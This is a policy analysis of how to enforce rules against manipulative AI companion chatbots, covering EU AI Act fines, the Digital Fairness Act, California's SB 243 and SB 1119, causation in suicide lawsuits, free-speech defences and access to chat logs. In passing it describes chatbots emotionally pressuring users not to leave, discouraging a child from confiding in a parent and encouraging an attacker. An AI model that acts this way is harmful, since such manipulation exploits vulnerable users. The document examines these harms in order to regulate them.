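**Public fines** deter large companies best when they rise with turnover. The AI Act caps fines at a fixed sum or a share of turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. An AI companion start-up with €20 million in turnover could therefore owe at most €1.4 million for breaching Article 5, less than the fine Italy imposed on Luka under data protection law.

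Authorities have been able to impose fines under Article 5 since August 2025, six months after the ban began to apply, but none appears to have publicly penalised anyone. Some member states appointed their authorities late, and the requirement of significant harm makes a first case difficult. The absence of fines is therefore poor evidence that companies are complying.

Central enforcement by the European Commission would prevent a company from facing 27 separate investigations of the same app. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog says central enforcement is a major reason for making the Digital Fairness Act a regulation, since the Commission can only enforce rules that apply directly. The Commission would handle "widespread infringements with a Union dimension". National fines in coordinated cases would have a lower maximum, which each country would have to set at 4% or more of the company's turnover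 in the member states concerned. If a company had €10 billion in worldwide turnover and €400 million in those states, the Commission could fine it up to €600 million, while a 4% national maximum would be €16 million.

But a central authority can still be slow. Goutbeek (2025), in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, notes that the Commission had opened four investigations of TikTok since 2024 and reached a final decision in only one. In that case, TikTok had quickly withdrawn the feature at issue, a programme that paid people for screen time. Goutbeek blames the delays on long disputes over whether harm was "significant" or manipulation "material", and prefers clear prohibitions. The TikTok example supports this view, because the investigations were slow even with a central enforcer and the threat of a 6% fine.

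**Private suits** don't depend on a regulator's budget or priorities. SB 243 lets people sue if a violation has injured them, but not merely because a chatbot begged them to stay. A successful plaintiff can recover damages and legal fees. If a child missed 60 required reminders and a court counted each one as a separate violation, the statutory minimum would be $60,000, provided the child could show an injury.

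**A duty of care** requires a company to take reasonable precautions and lets it defend itself by showing that it did. The enforcer has to show what a careful company would have done, which usually takes expert evidence. SB 1119 makes this easier by requiring risk assessments and audits. Under its June version, the attorney general could share the confidential audit reports with public prosecutors. If a company identified pleading as a danger in its risk assessment and did nothing, the assessment would provide much of the evidence against it.

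Regulators could sensibly set fixed penalties for a few practices that a transcript can prove, such as a chatbot pressing users to stay when they say goodbye, and impose a duty of care for everything else.

### Causation in suicide cases

Suicide usually has several causes, so a company can point to a user's depression, troubles at school or earlier attempts and argue that the chatbot was at most a place where the user talked about them. Courts have also often treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation unless the defendant could have foreseen it.

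Statistics may not help an individual family, even if the danger is real. Suppose 10 in 100,000 users of a certain kind would die by suicide in a year, and a manipulative feature raises this to 15. The feature causes five of the 15 deaths, so the chance that it caused any particular one is a third:

(15 − 10) / 15 = 33%

An American civil plaintiff generally has to show that causation is more likely than not. To do that with statistics alone, the plaintiff would have to show that the feature more than doubles the risk. Among 10 million such users, the feature would cause 500 deaths a year. A regulator would therefore have a strong reason to ban it, even though no family could win a lawsuit by relying on the average increase in risk.

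Families who sue over a death need evidence about the person who died, such as a transcript in which the chatbot discourages them from telling a parent. Many states make the case somewhat easier by requiring proof that the product was a substantial factor in the death, not that it was the only cause.

The company's knowledge matters too. In a case over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company whose software had flagged a user as suicidal would find it harder to argue that it couldn't foresee a suicide. Legislators should make sure this doesn't discourage companies from detecting danger, for instance by treating a failure to look for obvious danger as carelessness in itself.

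Cases against social media companies suggest that the problem can be solved. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that verdicts in New Mexico and California in March 2026 found prominent companies liable for harm to minors. Those plaintiffs could draw on many more years of research than exist for chatbots.

### Free-speech defences

In the Florida shooting case, a victim's widow is also fighting a free-speech defence, arguing that the First Amendment can't shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. *Garcia* ended in a settlement, so it produced no appeal court decision on whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

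The defence is weakest against claims of false advertising, and fairly weak against rules on age checks, notifications or the use of data. It is strongest when the alleged wrong consists entirely of words, such as "I'll be lonely without you". An enforcer can argue more convincingly that the case concerns a product's design if they can show that the company chose those words because they kept people in the app. Showing this again requires the company's experiments as well as the transcript.

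### Access to the conversations

Users can usually export their own chats, but relatives may not know a dead person's password, and victims can't export the chats of an attacker whom a chatbot encouraged. Courts can order companies to disclose them. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge gave OpenAI until the 17th to give a woman's lawyers the chat logs of an ex-boyfriend she accused of stalking her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The process was quick, but it required a lawsuit and exposed the private conversations of someone who wasn't the defendant.

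Privacy protections can also destroy evidence. The June version of SB 1119 would have set children's accounts to permanently delete conversations within 48 hours by default. A mother who discovered her child's harmful relationship with a chatbot a week later might have no conversations left to show a court. Companies could keep a small, encrypted sample of conversations for auditors and store for longer any that triggered a crisis alert. None of these saved conversations should be available for advertising or training.

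Even when a state obtains the evidence, the public may have to wait to see it. Kentucky filed its complaint in January with many allegations blacked out and released the full version only in October. Other states, parents and researchers could have used the information in the meantime.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for legislation to override them. The order can't repeal those laws itself. Congress could override them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and no general override appears to have passed since.

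The FTC's July 2026 policy statement on companies that alter AI outputs to comply with state laws also appears to still be a proposal. For now, companies have to obey state chatbot laws unless a court blocks those laws.

The executive order exempts child-safety laws, so laws that protect adults from emotional manipulation are more exposed to an override. The lawsuits by state attorneys general are less exposed, because most of their claims rest on consumer protection statutes that apply to every business. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026) quotes lawyers who expect more states to use such statutes. An override limited to AI-specific laws would let those cases continue, but it would remove the clearer rules that could spare states from having to prove deception or harm each time.
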